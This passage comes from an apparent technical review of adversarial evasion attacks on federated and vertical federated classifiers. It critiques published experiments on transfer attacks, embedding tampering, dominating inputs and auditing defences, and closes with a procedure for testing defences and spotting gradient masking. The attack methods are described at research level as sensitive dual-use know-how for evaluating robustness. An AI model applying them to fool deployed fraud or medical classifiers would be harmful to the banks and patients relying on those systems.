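Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that attacks transfer better when clients share more layers. This interpretation fits the theory, but the success rate fell between three and four shared layers. More importantly, clean accuracy dropped from 0.82 with two shared layers to 0.43 with four. A model that misclassifies more than half of ordinary characters may be unusually easy to push towards a chosen label, or its unreliable scores may make it harder to push. A fairer test would vary the number of shared layers while keeping clean accuracy about the same.

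The rates are still much higher than the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found between ImageNet models. Handwritten characters are much simpler than photographs, so federated training doesn't explain the whole difference, but models that share layers would be expected to differ in this direction. The rates suggest that the spammer could realistically get a message into a particular folder of someone else's mail program.

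Later work has done little to test this. The supplement to the 2023 version describes targeted attacks only on defended models, and Li et al., Darzi et al. and Xiong et al. all measured untargeted attacks. The FEMNIST test therefore appears to be the main evidence on targeted attacks between undefended clients. It is too small to show how the success rate depends on the target label, the clients' data or the training method.

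### Using earlier versions of the global model

The server sends a client the new global model in every round the client joins. Darzi and colleagues tested whether an attacker can benefit from tracking these models across rounds. Their experiments used three clients, with brain scans showing two kinds of tumour (meningioma and glioma) and microscope images of lymph node tissue that may contain cancer.

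Their attacker prepares a perturbation during training and carries it from round to round:

1. In each of the last ten rounds, the attacker adds the current perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ and runs both versions through the new global model.
2. They compute how to change $\delta$ so that the output for $x + \delta$ moves further from the output for $x$.
3. They subtract the average from each colour channel of this gradient, which keeps it from growing too large, and project the result into the budget.
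4. After training, they add the stored perturbation to the image and continue with an ordinary attack such as PGD.

This resembles Liu and colleagues' method of crafting an example on several models at once, except that here the attacker gets the models from the server without extra work.

The table gives the average share of images whose label changed across all clients.

| Attack | Meningioma | Lymph node tissue | Glioma |
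|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 27.52% | 60.98% | 51.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 32.99% | 82.27% | 63.77% |
| Stored perturbation, then 1 step | 63.92% | 90.92% | 70.55% |

One step from the stored perturbation beat 40 steps of ordinary PGD on all three tasks, and took about 0.2 seconds per batch on the brain scans instead of nearly seven. But the comparison was unfair to ordinary PGD. Its step size was 0.001, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.02 from its starting point in 20 steps and 0.04 in 40, while the budget was 0.05. The stored perturbation could use the whole budget before the attack began. The small step size probably also explains why PGD did better with 40 steps than with 20, since the extra steps let it change pixels more.

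In a separate experiment, Darzi and colleagues varied the step size and found that 0.005 worked best. PGD can cross the whole perturbation budget in ten steps of that size. The stored perturbation still raised the success rate against other clients, but the gain varied by dataset and was largest for glioma. Earlier models seem to help an attacker somewhat, though less than the table suggests.

The reported time of 0.2 seconds can hardly include the work of preparing the perturbation over ten rounds, since a single PGD step takes about 0.17 seconds on the brain scans. The method suits an attacker who has spare computing power during training and needs to act quickly later. It also seems to require having the images in advance, because it updates the perturbation on the same test images in each round. It could therefore work for a spammer who knows months ahead what they want to advertise,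 but not for someone who wants to alter a new patient's scan.

These success rates are not directly comparable with one minus the robust accuracies above, because they count any change of label. The lymph node models mislabeled 23% of images before the attack. That task has only two labels, so changing a wrong label corrects it, but Darzi and colleagues would count this as a success. The average also appears to include the attacker's own model, on which the attack nearly always worked better. In the step-size experiment, the attacks fooled the other clients about 40% to 60% of the time.

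That is far below the 100% that Kim and colleagues measured for FedAvg, although Darzi and colleagues also combined the models with FedAvg. A likely reason is that their clients and server added random noise to the parameters, which leaves clients with slightly different models.

### Undefended models in 2026

The early experiments by Kim et al. and Darzi et al. used small networks and mostly simple attacks. In 2026, Xiong et al. repeated the basic test with larger networks and attacks designed to transfer between models. They trained two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and WideResNet-28-10, with FedProx on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each attacker used their own locally trained copy of the model as the surrogate and ran the attack for 100 steps.

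The comparison covered four attacks. BIM is essentially PGD without a random starting point. DIFGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. VMIFGSM and VNIFGSM keep a running average of past gradients and also use gradients from nearby points, which smooths out directions specific to the surrogate.

Robust accuracy fell below 1% for every combination of dataset, network and attack, with both IID and non-IID data. Clean accuracy in the same experiments ranged from 75.56% to 97.78%. Non-IID data made the models less accurate on ordinary images, by 13 percentage points for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and gave no useful protection against the attacks.

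BIM did as well as the more elaborate attacks on this measure, so the attackers did not need recent techniques. The main reason is probably that FedProx clients' models remain very similar. The clients share a starting point and the FedProx penalty, and they train on their own data for only one pass per round in the IID setting and three in the non-IID setting. By contrast, the clients that trained alone in Kim and colleagues' experiments shared only the task and the architecture.

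Xiong and colleagues write that attacks were slightly less effective against undefended models when the data were non-IID. Their results tables can't confirm this because they list robust accuracy as "< 1" for both IID and non-IID data. These figures are also hard to reconcile with their finding elsewhere in the paper that the attack success rate fell steeply as the distance between two clients' parameters grew. If robust accuracy is always below 1%, the average success rate has almost no room to vary. The two experiments may have used different settings, or the attack may have failed in a few pairs where the two clients were very different.

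Xiong and colleagues list Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and both 10 and 100 clients, but don't specify which settings the tables use, so readers can't tell how skewed the data were. With a parameter of 1, many clients still have a few images of most classes. The result shows that moderately non-IID data do not protect FedProx clients, but it is weaker evidence about clients whose data barely overlap.

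### Attacks from data alone

Li and colleagues tested their data-only attacker mainly on CIFAR-10. They divided the 50,000 training images evenly among 100 clients, trained a shared model with FedAvg, and trained the surrogate on some of the clients' images. Their main measure was the transfer rate.

The basic attack had a transfer rate of around 3% when the surrogate was trained on data from only one or two clients (500 or 1,000 images). Li and colleagues then applied two common training techniques. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and they added altered copies of the clients' images to the dataset. The transfer rate rose to 36% with one client, 48% with two, about 70% with five and 80% with seven.

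Better attacks also needed data from fewer clients. AutoAttack, the combination of attacks by Croce and Hein, reached a transfer rate above 80% with data from only three clients. An attack that exploits the shortcut connections in ResNet networks needed ten. These figures are all for ResNet-50. The smaller network that Li and colleagues tested was harder to attack. With data from 20 clients, the transfer rate was 50%, compared with 90% for ResNet-50.

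Most federations of hospitals or banks have far fewer than 100 members, so each member holds a larger share of the data. With ten clients, one malicious client achieved a transfer rate above 60%, and two achieved 90%. With 30 clients, three attackers achieved more than 70%, and five reached 90%. The attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the training data, and in a small federation one participant may hold enough to succeed.

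These results are limited to IID data, where each client had a small but representative sample with about 50 images of every class. In a non-IID federation, one client might have images of only two classes, and a surrogate trained on them would have no examples of the other eight to learn from. Li and colleagues did study non-IID data, but mainly with a surrogate trained on all clients' data. An attacker with only a few clients' skewed data could succeed much less often than in these results.

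#### Imitating federated training

For ResNet-50, the transfer rate rose to about 90% when the surrogate was trained on data from 20 clients, then declined with more data, to 72% when it was trained on all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the surrogate improves at first because it becomes more accurate and so more like the victim. Once it is accurate enough, they suggest, the remaining difference affecting how well it works is that the victim learned through federated training and the surrogate from a single pool of data.

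They tested this by training the surrogate with federated learning on simulated clients. With this surrogate, the transfer rate kept rising as the attacker gained more data, reaching 99%.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the real federation divided its data. In four repetitions, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between surrogates that used the victim's division and surrogates that used a different random one. The advantage seems to come from the training procedure. The spammer can therefore use other people's mail without knowing who received which message, as long as they train the surrogate on it with something like FedAvg.

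#### Comparison with queries

An attacker without the model could also query it and train a surrogate on its outputs. Li and colleagues compared this with their own approach, using the same amount of data. The query-based surrogate was slightly better than one trained on the clients' data in the ordinary way. But the federated surrogate, which required no queries to the victim's model, beat the query-based one at every amount of data they tested.

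An attacker could combine the two approaches by first training a federated surrogate and then using a small number of queries to correct it where its predictions differ from the victim's. Li and colleagues expect this to increase the transfer rate but did not test it.

### Skewed data and averaging

To find out what makes a federated model harder to attack, Li and colleagues varied its training and measured how the transfer rate changed. The table gives Spearman coefficients, where a negative value means the transfer rate tended to fall as the quantity in the first column rose.

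| What they increased | ResNet-50 | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Maximum classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Maximum classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Inequality in the amount of data per client | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate trained on all data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate trained on 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

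Attacks transferred less well when more clients shared the data and when each client had fewer classes. The evidence on unequal amounts of data is weaker, because the coefficient for ResNet-50 is borderline and there is no relationship for the smaller network. A Spearman coefficient also measures only how consistent a trend is, so a value of −0.8 could accompany a fall in the transfer rate from 90% to 30% or a fall from 90% to 85%, which would be too small to matter to a victim.

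The effect of averaging is the most consistent of these. Picking more clients in each round lowered the transfer rate for both networks and both surrogates. The same trend appeared when Li and colleagues replaced the plain average with three other ways of combining updates, all designed to resist poisoning. The server's operator can choose the number of clients per round, but not the mix of classes, so Li and colleagues recommend picking more clients as a defence.

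They explain the effect with a standard result about averages. Let $f_n$ be the average of the outputs of $n$ models, each trained on its own random sample of data, and let $\bar f$ be the average over all possible samples. For an altered input $x'$ with the correct answer $y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f_n(x')\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar f(x')\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f(x') - f(x')\rVert^2$$

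The first term on the right is the error that all such models share. The second comes from differences between individual models, which averaging partly cancels. If the shared error is 0.4 and individual variation adds 0.3, one model has an expected error of 0.70, an average of ten has 0.43, and an average of a thousand still has 0.40.

The formula describes FedAvg only loosely. FedAvg averages the models' parameters, which for a neural network is not the same as averaging their outputs. The clients in a round start from the same global model, so their models are not independent, and the variation shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. The formula also assumes that the altered input doesn't depend on the models in the average, which is reasonable if the attacker crafted it on a separate surrogate, but false if the attacker is a client who has the averaged model and can search it directly for weaknesses.

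### Why federated models seem both robust and defenceless

Li and colleagues conclude that federated models are more robust than centralised ones, which are trained on pooled data, but Kim and colleagues found that FedAvg clients could not withstand attacks from one another at all. These findings are compatible because the attackers know different things. Li and colleagues' own results show this, because they attacked the same kinds of model with different surrogates. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-50 victim still classified correctly. Both victims classified about 90% of unattacked images correctly.

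| Model on which the attacker crafted the images | Federated victim | Centralised victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own model | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Another federated model | 0.15% | 2.01% |
| Another centralised model | 24.28% | 7.41% |

The federated victim has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the attacker trained a surrogate in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues' FedAvg attacker belongs in the first row, because all clients have the same model, and the federated victim is as vulnerable there as they found. The second row is more worrying for anyone who hopes to protect a federated model by hiding its parameters, because an attacker with a separately trained federated model did almost as well as one with the victim's exact parameters.

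That surrogate was trained on all the training data, which no real client would have. An attack using data from only a few clients would work less well. But the federated victim's 24% robust accuracy against a centralised surrogate reflects a mismatch between two training methods, and an attacker who knows the victim uses federated learning can remove most of that mismatch.

Li and colleagues also argue that federated models are more robust when the attacker has the victim's model. On CIFAR-10, the 0.04 percentage point difference in the first row is too small to matter, and it reversed when they trained both models for longer. Their stronger evidence comes from ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs, where the federated model correctly classified 13.42% of attacked images and the centralised model 3.68%.

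The 13.42% is probably too high, though. When the attacker used another federated model as the surrogate, the same kind of federated victim classified only 2.29% of the attacked images correctly. An attacker who has the victim's model could also send those images, so the best attack with full knowledge should leave accuracy at about 2.29% or lower. If the two experiments used the same settings, PGD must have missed changes that would have worked, and the apparent advantage of federated training on ImageNet200 comes from a weak attack on the victim's own model.

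## Attacks when each party holds different features

In vertical federated learning, several parties hold different information about the same people and must cooperate for every prediction, whereas in the systems described so far, each client has complete examples and a full copy of the model. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay. The bank has records of their income and past loans, an online shop has records of what they buy, and a phone company has records of whether they pay their bills on time.

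Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, describe the usual arrangement. One party, here the bank, has the labels (who repaid past loans) and starts the project, while the others contribute only features. The parties match their records to find the customers they have in common, then make each prediction in three steps:

1. Each party $m$ runs its features $x_m$ through its own model $f_m$. The output is an embedding $h_m$, a list of numbers that summarises those features.
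2. The parties send their embeddings to a server, which the bank or a trusted third party may run.
3. The server's model $f_0$ combines the embeddings into a probability for each label:

$$p = f_0([h_1, \dots, h_M]), \qquad h_m = f_m(x_m)$$

During training, the server sends each party the gradient for its own embedding, so the party can improve its model without seeing anyone else's data.

### What the attacker knows and controls

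An attacker at the shop has the shop's features, model and embeddings, and in many systems also sees the final prediction. Unlike the spammer in the FedEM example, they can change only part of the input, and they don't have the server's model or the other parties' features.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the server approves a loan if this score is above zero:

$$1.0 \times \text{bank} + 0.5 \times \text{shop} + 2.0 \times \text{phone}$$

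An applicant has the embeddings $-2$, $1$ and $0.4$, which give a score of $-0.7$, so the server rejects the loan. An attacker can raise one embedding by 1. If they raise the shop's, the score only rises to $-0.2$ and the server still rejects the loan. If they raise the phone company's, the score rises to $1.3$ and the server approves it. The attacker can't see the weights, so they have to find out by experiment which embedding to change.

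### Changing messages on their way to the server

Yao and colleagues study an attacker outside the federation who intercepts messages between the parties and the server. The attacker can read, replay and change the embeddings on up to $C$ of the $M$ channels, and can see the predictions that the server sends to all parties. The server accepts repeated requests about the same person in case messages get lost, so the attacker can try up to 2,000 versions of an embedding.

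The budget lets each number in an embedding change by at most $\beta$ times the range of the original values. If those values run from $-1$ to $3$, a $\beta$ of 0.3 allows changes of up to 1.2. Because the budget applies to embeddings rather than inputs, the altered values need not match what any real customer's features would produce.

The targeted attack aims for a chosen label $y_v$, and the untargeted attack aims for any label other than the model's original one, $y_u$.

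PGD needs a gradient, which the attacker can't compute without the server's model. Yao and colleagues estimate it with natural evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes and favours those that help. If $\eta$ is the current perturbation, the attacker draws $n$ random vectors $\delta_j$, asks the server about each slightly shifted version, and computes

$$\nabla_\eta L(\eta) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\, L(\eta + \sigma\delta_j)$$

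where $\sigma$ sets the size of the shifts. The loss $L$ is the ordinary loss on $y_v$ for a targeted attack, and minus the loss on $y_u$ for an untargeted one.

For example, suppose the perturbation is a single number, and the loss is 1.9 when the attacker raises it by 0.1 and 2.1 when they lower it by 0.1. The formula gives a slope of $-1$, so the attacker raises the number to lower the loss. Real embeddings have many numbers, so each estimate takes many requests. With 100 requests per estimate, a limit of 2,000 requests allows about 20 steps.

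### Choosing the channels

An attacker choosing two channels among seven parties has 21 possible pairs, and one choosing three among 28 parties has 3,276 combinations. Yao and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each combination of channels is a machine, and its reward is the attack's success rate on a batch of people. The attacker wants to find the best combination without wasting too many rounds on bad ones.

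A standard solution is Thompson sampling. For each combination, the attacker keeps an average of past success rates and draws a random number near that average. The draws vary more widely for combinations the attacker has tried less often. The attacker uses the combination with the highest draw, so it still sometimes tries untested ones.

Yao and colleagues add a filter to Thompson sampling: after some warm-up rounds, the attacker ignores any combination whose best results fall short of the current leader's average. If only $D$ of the $N$ combinations are competitive in this sense, the attacker spends a bounded number of rounds on each of the others. Under plain Thompson sampling, that number grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. The filter can eliminate the best combination if the warm-up is too short, so they recommend two to five warm-up rounds per combination.

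In one experiment on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the method first settled on a poor pair of channels and consistently chose the best pair only after 140 rounds. At 128 images per round, that took about 18,000 images, each with up to 2,000 requests. The method therefore suits someone who can intercept traffic for a long time, but not someone applying for a single loan.

### Success rates for both goals

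Yao and colleagues tested six datasets in 2024, dividing the features among six to ten parties and attacking two channels. They report success rates of 38% to 99% for targeted attacks and 41% to 99% for untargeted ones. The table shows each dataset's approximate range, taken from their charts, across good and bad choices of channels. Their method came close to the results of the best pair of channels.

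| Dataset | Labels | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 26–40% ($\beta = 0.15$) | 65–85% ($\beta = 0.1$) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20–70% ($\beta = 0.08$) | 50–90% ($\beta = 0.08$) |
| Caltech-7 (photographs of objects) | 7 | 10–40% ($\beta = 0.3$) | 10–50% ($\beta = 0.3$) |
| Credit (loan defaults) | 2 | 20–100% ($\beta = 0.3$) | Same attack |
| Real-Sim (text classification) | 2 | 10–60% ($\beta = 0.3$) | Same attack |
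| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 60–85% ($\beta = 0.05$) | Same attack |

On FashionMNIST, the untargeted attack did better with every tested choice of channels than the targeted attack did with its best choice, despite having a smaller budget. Success generally rose with more channels, more requests or a larger budget, but raising $\beta$ above 0.3 made almost no difference to the targeted attack on FashionMNIST.

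They also tested three defences on FashionMNIST:

- Randomised smoothing adds noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over 100 predictions.
- Dropout randomly switches off 30% of the units in each hidden layer of the server's model, so that it relies less on any one of them.
- Manifold projection passes the embeddings through an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reconstruct normal embeddings and tends to remove unusual changes.

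Smoothing, dropout and manifold projection all reduced the success of targeted attacks. Against untargeted attacks, smoothing and dropout made little difference, while manifold projection reduced the success rate by 35% to 72%. None of the three defences stopped every attack. Smoothing was tested with $\beta$ = 0.3 against targeted attacks and $\beta$ = 0.1 against untargeted ones, so the difference in its results may not be due to the type of attack.

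Ordinary encryption with authentication would stop this attacker more directly, because they couldn't read the messages or change them unnoticed, but a dishonest party could still alter its embedding before encrypting it.

### One party that controls the result

In the loan example, suppose the bank's embedding never falls below $-5$ and the phone company's never falls below $-1$. If the server accepts any number, the shop can send 20 for every applicant. The score is then at least $-5 + 10 - 2 = 3$, so the server approves everyone. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial dominating input and proves that such inputs exist for two common types of vertical model. In practice, the paper counts an input as dominating if it produces the attacker's chosen label with at least 95% of the other party's test inputs.

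This is a stricter goal than ordinary targeted evasion, where the altered input needs to work only once. Vertical systems often pay parties according to how much their data contributed to each prediction, so a party that dominates the result can also take most of the money.

To build a dominating input, the attacker needs some examples of what the other party might submit. Pang and colleagues suggest recruiting a few customers who give the bank ordinary-looking data and share it with the attacker. For handwritten digits cut in half, 20 examples were enough. The attacker then estimates gradients from the joint predictions and changes their own input to favour the chosen label while reducing the other party's influence.

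The table gives the share of the attacker's inputs that could be made to dominate. In the last column, each change had to stay within the feature's normal variance.

| Dataset | Already dominating | Unlimited changes | Limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE (images and text) | 0.0% | 45.2% | 40.0% |
| Credit | 25.0% | 99.0% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle | 0.9% | 96.4% | 87.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.9% | 78.8% | 33.9% |
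| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 97.7% | 91.3% |

On Credit, a quarter of the unaltered inputs already dominated, so the attack accounts for only part of the 54.1%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of dominating inputs from 2.6% to 91.3%. Pang and colleagues suggest that half a photograph often gives the model little information, which makes the honest party's half easy to override.

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how many features a party needs to attack the model. The simpler of its attacks, replay, requires no optimisation. The dishonest party saves its embeddings for customers whom the model confidently approves, then submits one of those embeddings for an applicant who should be rejected. A check for unnatural values may not detect the substitution, because the embedding is genuine but belongs to someone else.

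The stronger attack estimates gradients from the server's responses and uses them to generate a new embedding. The attacker prepares this embedding in advance using other customers, because a loan applicant may be allowed only one application in a given period. The attacker designs each embedding to change predictions from one particular class to another, such as from "bankrupt" to "not bankrupt".

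On two-label tasks with tables or text, attacks using the generated embeddings succeeded nearly 99% of the time when the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed more than half of the features to succeed considerably often. On a dataset of facial expressions, success reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the features. When parties split a table, each holds whole attributes, such as income, but when they split an image, a party may hold only part of an object.

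Qiu and colleagues also let the attacker poison training by adding a pattern to 1% of the examples from the target class. With half of the CIFAR-10 features, this raised the success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%. The attack also relied on poisoning to reach close to 90% success on a two-label task with only 10% of the features, so that result overstates what a party could do if it behaved honestly until training ended.

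### Tampering without queries

These attacks depend on feedback from the server or other information that may be hard to get. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* criticises most earlier attacks as impractical because they need queries, complete test examples or labelled data.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, remove the need for queries, though not for labels. Their attack, VeFIT, is untargeted. It comes from a party that supplies features, such as a payment company helping a bank to detect card fraud:

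1. The company trains honestly, but uses the gradients it receives to infer the labels of some training examples. The experiments assume it has 10% of the labels.
2. It trains a surrogate for the bank's part of the model on its own embeddings and these labels.
3. It uses the surrogate to find one change to its data and one to its model that together cause errors while keeping the embeddings close to normal.
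4. After training, it applies the same two changes to any prediction it wants to spoil.

The last step adds almost no time, which matters when a bank must approve a card payment quickly. The table shows the accuracy of the joint predictions when the attacker tampered with all of them.

| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
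| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

The first two tasks have only two labels, and accuracy on them fell to about the level of random guessing, possibly because the same change pushes every case towards the same label, which is correct about half the time if the labels are equally common. As with the fake-news classifier, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the attack leads the model to approve fraudulent payments or decline genuine ones.

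Three existing poisoning detectors found only 29% of the tampered predictions on average. About half of their alarms were false, which is no better than chance because the attacker had tampered with half of the predictions in this test. Detectors can also miss targeted attacks. *VTarbel* (2025) presents a targeted attack that needs little knowledge of the system and evaded two anomaly detectors in tests on seven datasets.

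### Auditing a sample of predictions

Huang and colleagues propose checking the payment company's calculations instead of looking for unusual embeddings. Their method, VeFIA, uses a protected area of the company's processor that the company can't alter. Before the project starts, this area stores a hash of the company's data, a short code that changes if the data change. It also stores a hash of the trained model. The bank then secretly chooses some predictions to check. The protected hardware confirms the hashes and recalculates the first layers of the company's model, and an independent coordinator calculates the rest. If the result differs from the embedding the company sent, the bank knows something is wrong.

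The secret choice matters because checking every prediction would be too slow. If the company tampers with a share $K$ of $N$ predictions and the bank checks a share $W$, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N - KN}{WN} \Big/ \binom{N}{WN} \;\approx\; 1 - (1-K)^{WN}$$

where the approximation holds if the bank checks only a small share. Huang and colleagues report that VeFIA detects tampering with 99.99% probability once it affects more than 5.4% of predictions. However, 5.4% is an average over four very different datasets. On CIFAR-10, the bank could check only 0.35% of 15,000 predictions without causing delays, or about 53. By the formula, it would then notice 5.4% tampering about 95% of the time, and reaching 99.99% would require the company to tamper with about 16%.

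The method is much weaker against a company that alters a single prediction, because the chance of catching it is $W$. At the sampling rates in these experiments, $W$ is 39.6% for card fraud and 0.35% for CIFAR-10. Auditing therefore works well against an attacker who wants to ruin the bank's accuracy, which takes many altered predictions, but an attacker who wants one fraudulent loan approved could easily escape it, especially when checks are rare.

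The hashes also cover only data that existed when the protected hardware recorded them. A payment company's customer data changes every day, so a working system would also need a trustworthy way to record new data.

### Comparing the two goals

Among these studies, only Yao and colleagues tested both targeted and untargeted attacks on tasks with more than two labels. Untargeted attacks did better on all three datasets with such tasks, by a wide margin on FashionMNIST and a smaller one on Caltech-7. The size of the gap is uncertain because each targeted test used only one target label and the two attacks started from different inputs.

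Even a precise measurement of this gap would not apply directly to clients who share a whole model. Yao and colleagues' attacker tests each change on the system they want to fool, so the attack doesn't have to transfer between models. A targeted attack therefore fails either because no allowed change to the two embeddings produces the chosen label or because the search didn't find one. A client with a whole model can change the entire input and calculate exact gradients, but its attack also has to transfer to the victim's model unless the two models are identical.

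## How to test a defence with both kinds of attack

A useful defence makes a client's model harder for other clients to fool without making it much less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers test a defence by attacking it. If the attack fails, either the defence works or the attack was weak, and it is easy to confuse the two. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly broken most published defences, and they blamed much of this on faulty tests.

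### The test, step by step

1. Write down what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The spammer might want any folder except spam, or the receipts folder in particular. They have their own copy of the filter and may change five words per message.
2. Train the federation twice on the same division of data, once with the defence and once without it.
3. Choose pairs of clients, one as the attacker and one as the victim. Forty clients make 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs, so a random sample may have to do. It should include clients with similar data as well as clients with very different data.
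4. Pick test inputs that no client trained on, and one or more target labels for each.
5. Alter each input on the attacker's surrogate, once for the untargeted goal and once for each target, without looking at the victim's answers.
6. Run the original and altered inputs through the victim's model and record the labels.
7. Use these labels to calculate clean accuracy, untargeted robust accuracy and targeted success for both federations.

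Testing the attack on an undefended federation checks whether the attack works. If it cannot fool undefended clients, its failure against defended clients is little evidence that the defence works.

The researcher should first assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret, but only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. The private weights in FedEM meet neither condition. A client cannot replace them with random new ones because they are fitted to its data, and an attacker can work them out from a few queries if the filter returns exact probabilities.

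The fifth step produces several altered versions of each input. A white-box attacker can try them all on the victim's model in advance, so the test can count a success if any version works. A grey-box attacker who can't query the victim doesn't know which version will transfer. The spammer can send every version, so the test can fairly count any success here too. But a loan applicant may get only one attempt, so the researcher should pick one version using the surrogate alone and score only that one.

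### What each goal reveals

Defence papers usually report untargeted attacks, while attack papers usually report targeted ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that both kinds of paper report whichever result is stronger. A model that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one, so an untargeted attack is the stricter test of a defence.

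The targeted success rate measures how much control the attacker has over the outcome. Suppose a researcher alters 100 spam messages, aiming for the receipts folder, and the victim's mail program sorts them as follows:

| Federation | Spam | Personal | Work | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 10 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| With the defence | 20 | 35 | 35 | 10 |

The defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 60% to 10%, but 80 of the 100 messages still avoided the spam folder. It would help against someone who needs a message filed as a receipt but do little against an ordinary spammer. Personalisation could plausibly have this effect, since models tend to differ less in where the correct label's region ends than in which label they assign beyond it.

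Croce and Hein included targeted attacks in AutoAttack because these can find errors that an untargeted attack misses. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- an untargeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss
- the same method aimed at nine target labels in turn, with a different loss called DLR
- FAB, also aimed at nine labels, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
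- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main benchmark for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). However, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that some newer attacks outperform AutoAttack without combining several methods.

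The AutoAttack results for three defended CIFAR-10 models show how much a single untargeted attack can miss. The last three columns give robust accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| B | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| C | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

A researcher who ran only the cross-entropy attack would rank the models in exactly the wrong order. Changing the loss and adding targets both help correct the ranking. On model A, the new loss caused nearly all of the drop in robust accuracy. On model B, it lowered robust accuracy by 22 percentage points, and adding targets lowered it by another 12. A test that changes the goal and the loss together can't separate these effects.

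### Gradient masking

Model A looked robust because the attack's gradient was misleading. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless for finding adversarial inputs, but those inputs still fool the model.

Rescaling a model's scores is enough to stop PGD without making the model more robust. Suppose a filter gives a message a score of 2 for "spam" and 0 for "legitimate", which makes the probability of spam 88%. If we multiply both scores by 100, the filter makes the same decisions, but the probability of "legitimate" falls to about $10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then also zero, so PGD leaves the message unchanged, even though the edits that fooled the filter before would still fool it.

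Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence. Their cross-entropy attack left its robust accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Simply dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss avoids the problem by using a ratio of scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

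Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 scales both the numerator and denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same. The formula needs at least three labels, and the targeted version needs at least four. For a mail filter with only two labels, spam and legitimate, a researcher can use the difference between the two scores. Rescaling the scores then changes the size of the gradient but not the signs of its entries, and a sign step uses only the signs.

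Some defences mask gradients by making the model's output change abruptly. One that Tramèr and colleagues studied keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many activations on or off. They estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small changes to the input and then ran PGD for 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. This model also used adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked inputs with correct labels to the training data. It would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

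Masking can also happen by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes research that found masking in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, under certain batch sizes and learning rates.

Masking can also mislead the researcher in a federated test, because the attacker's own copy of the model usually has the same defence as the victim's. If the defence masks gradients, the attacker's copy produces weak adversarial inputs, and every victim looks safe. A real attacker could instead train an undefended surrogate on their own data. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks transferred from a separate model are particularly effective against masked gradients, and they advise making that model as similar to the victim's as possible. A grey-box test should therefore include at least one undefended surrogate. The undefended federation from the second step provides one, although using it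 favours the attacker, who in practice would have to train their own.

Several results suggest masking:

- One gradient step does better than many.
- A search without gradients does better than PGD.
- Inputs from a surrogate fool the victim's model more often than inputs crafted on that model itself.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- Accuracy stays well above chance when the budget is enormous.

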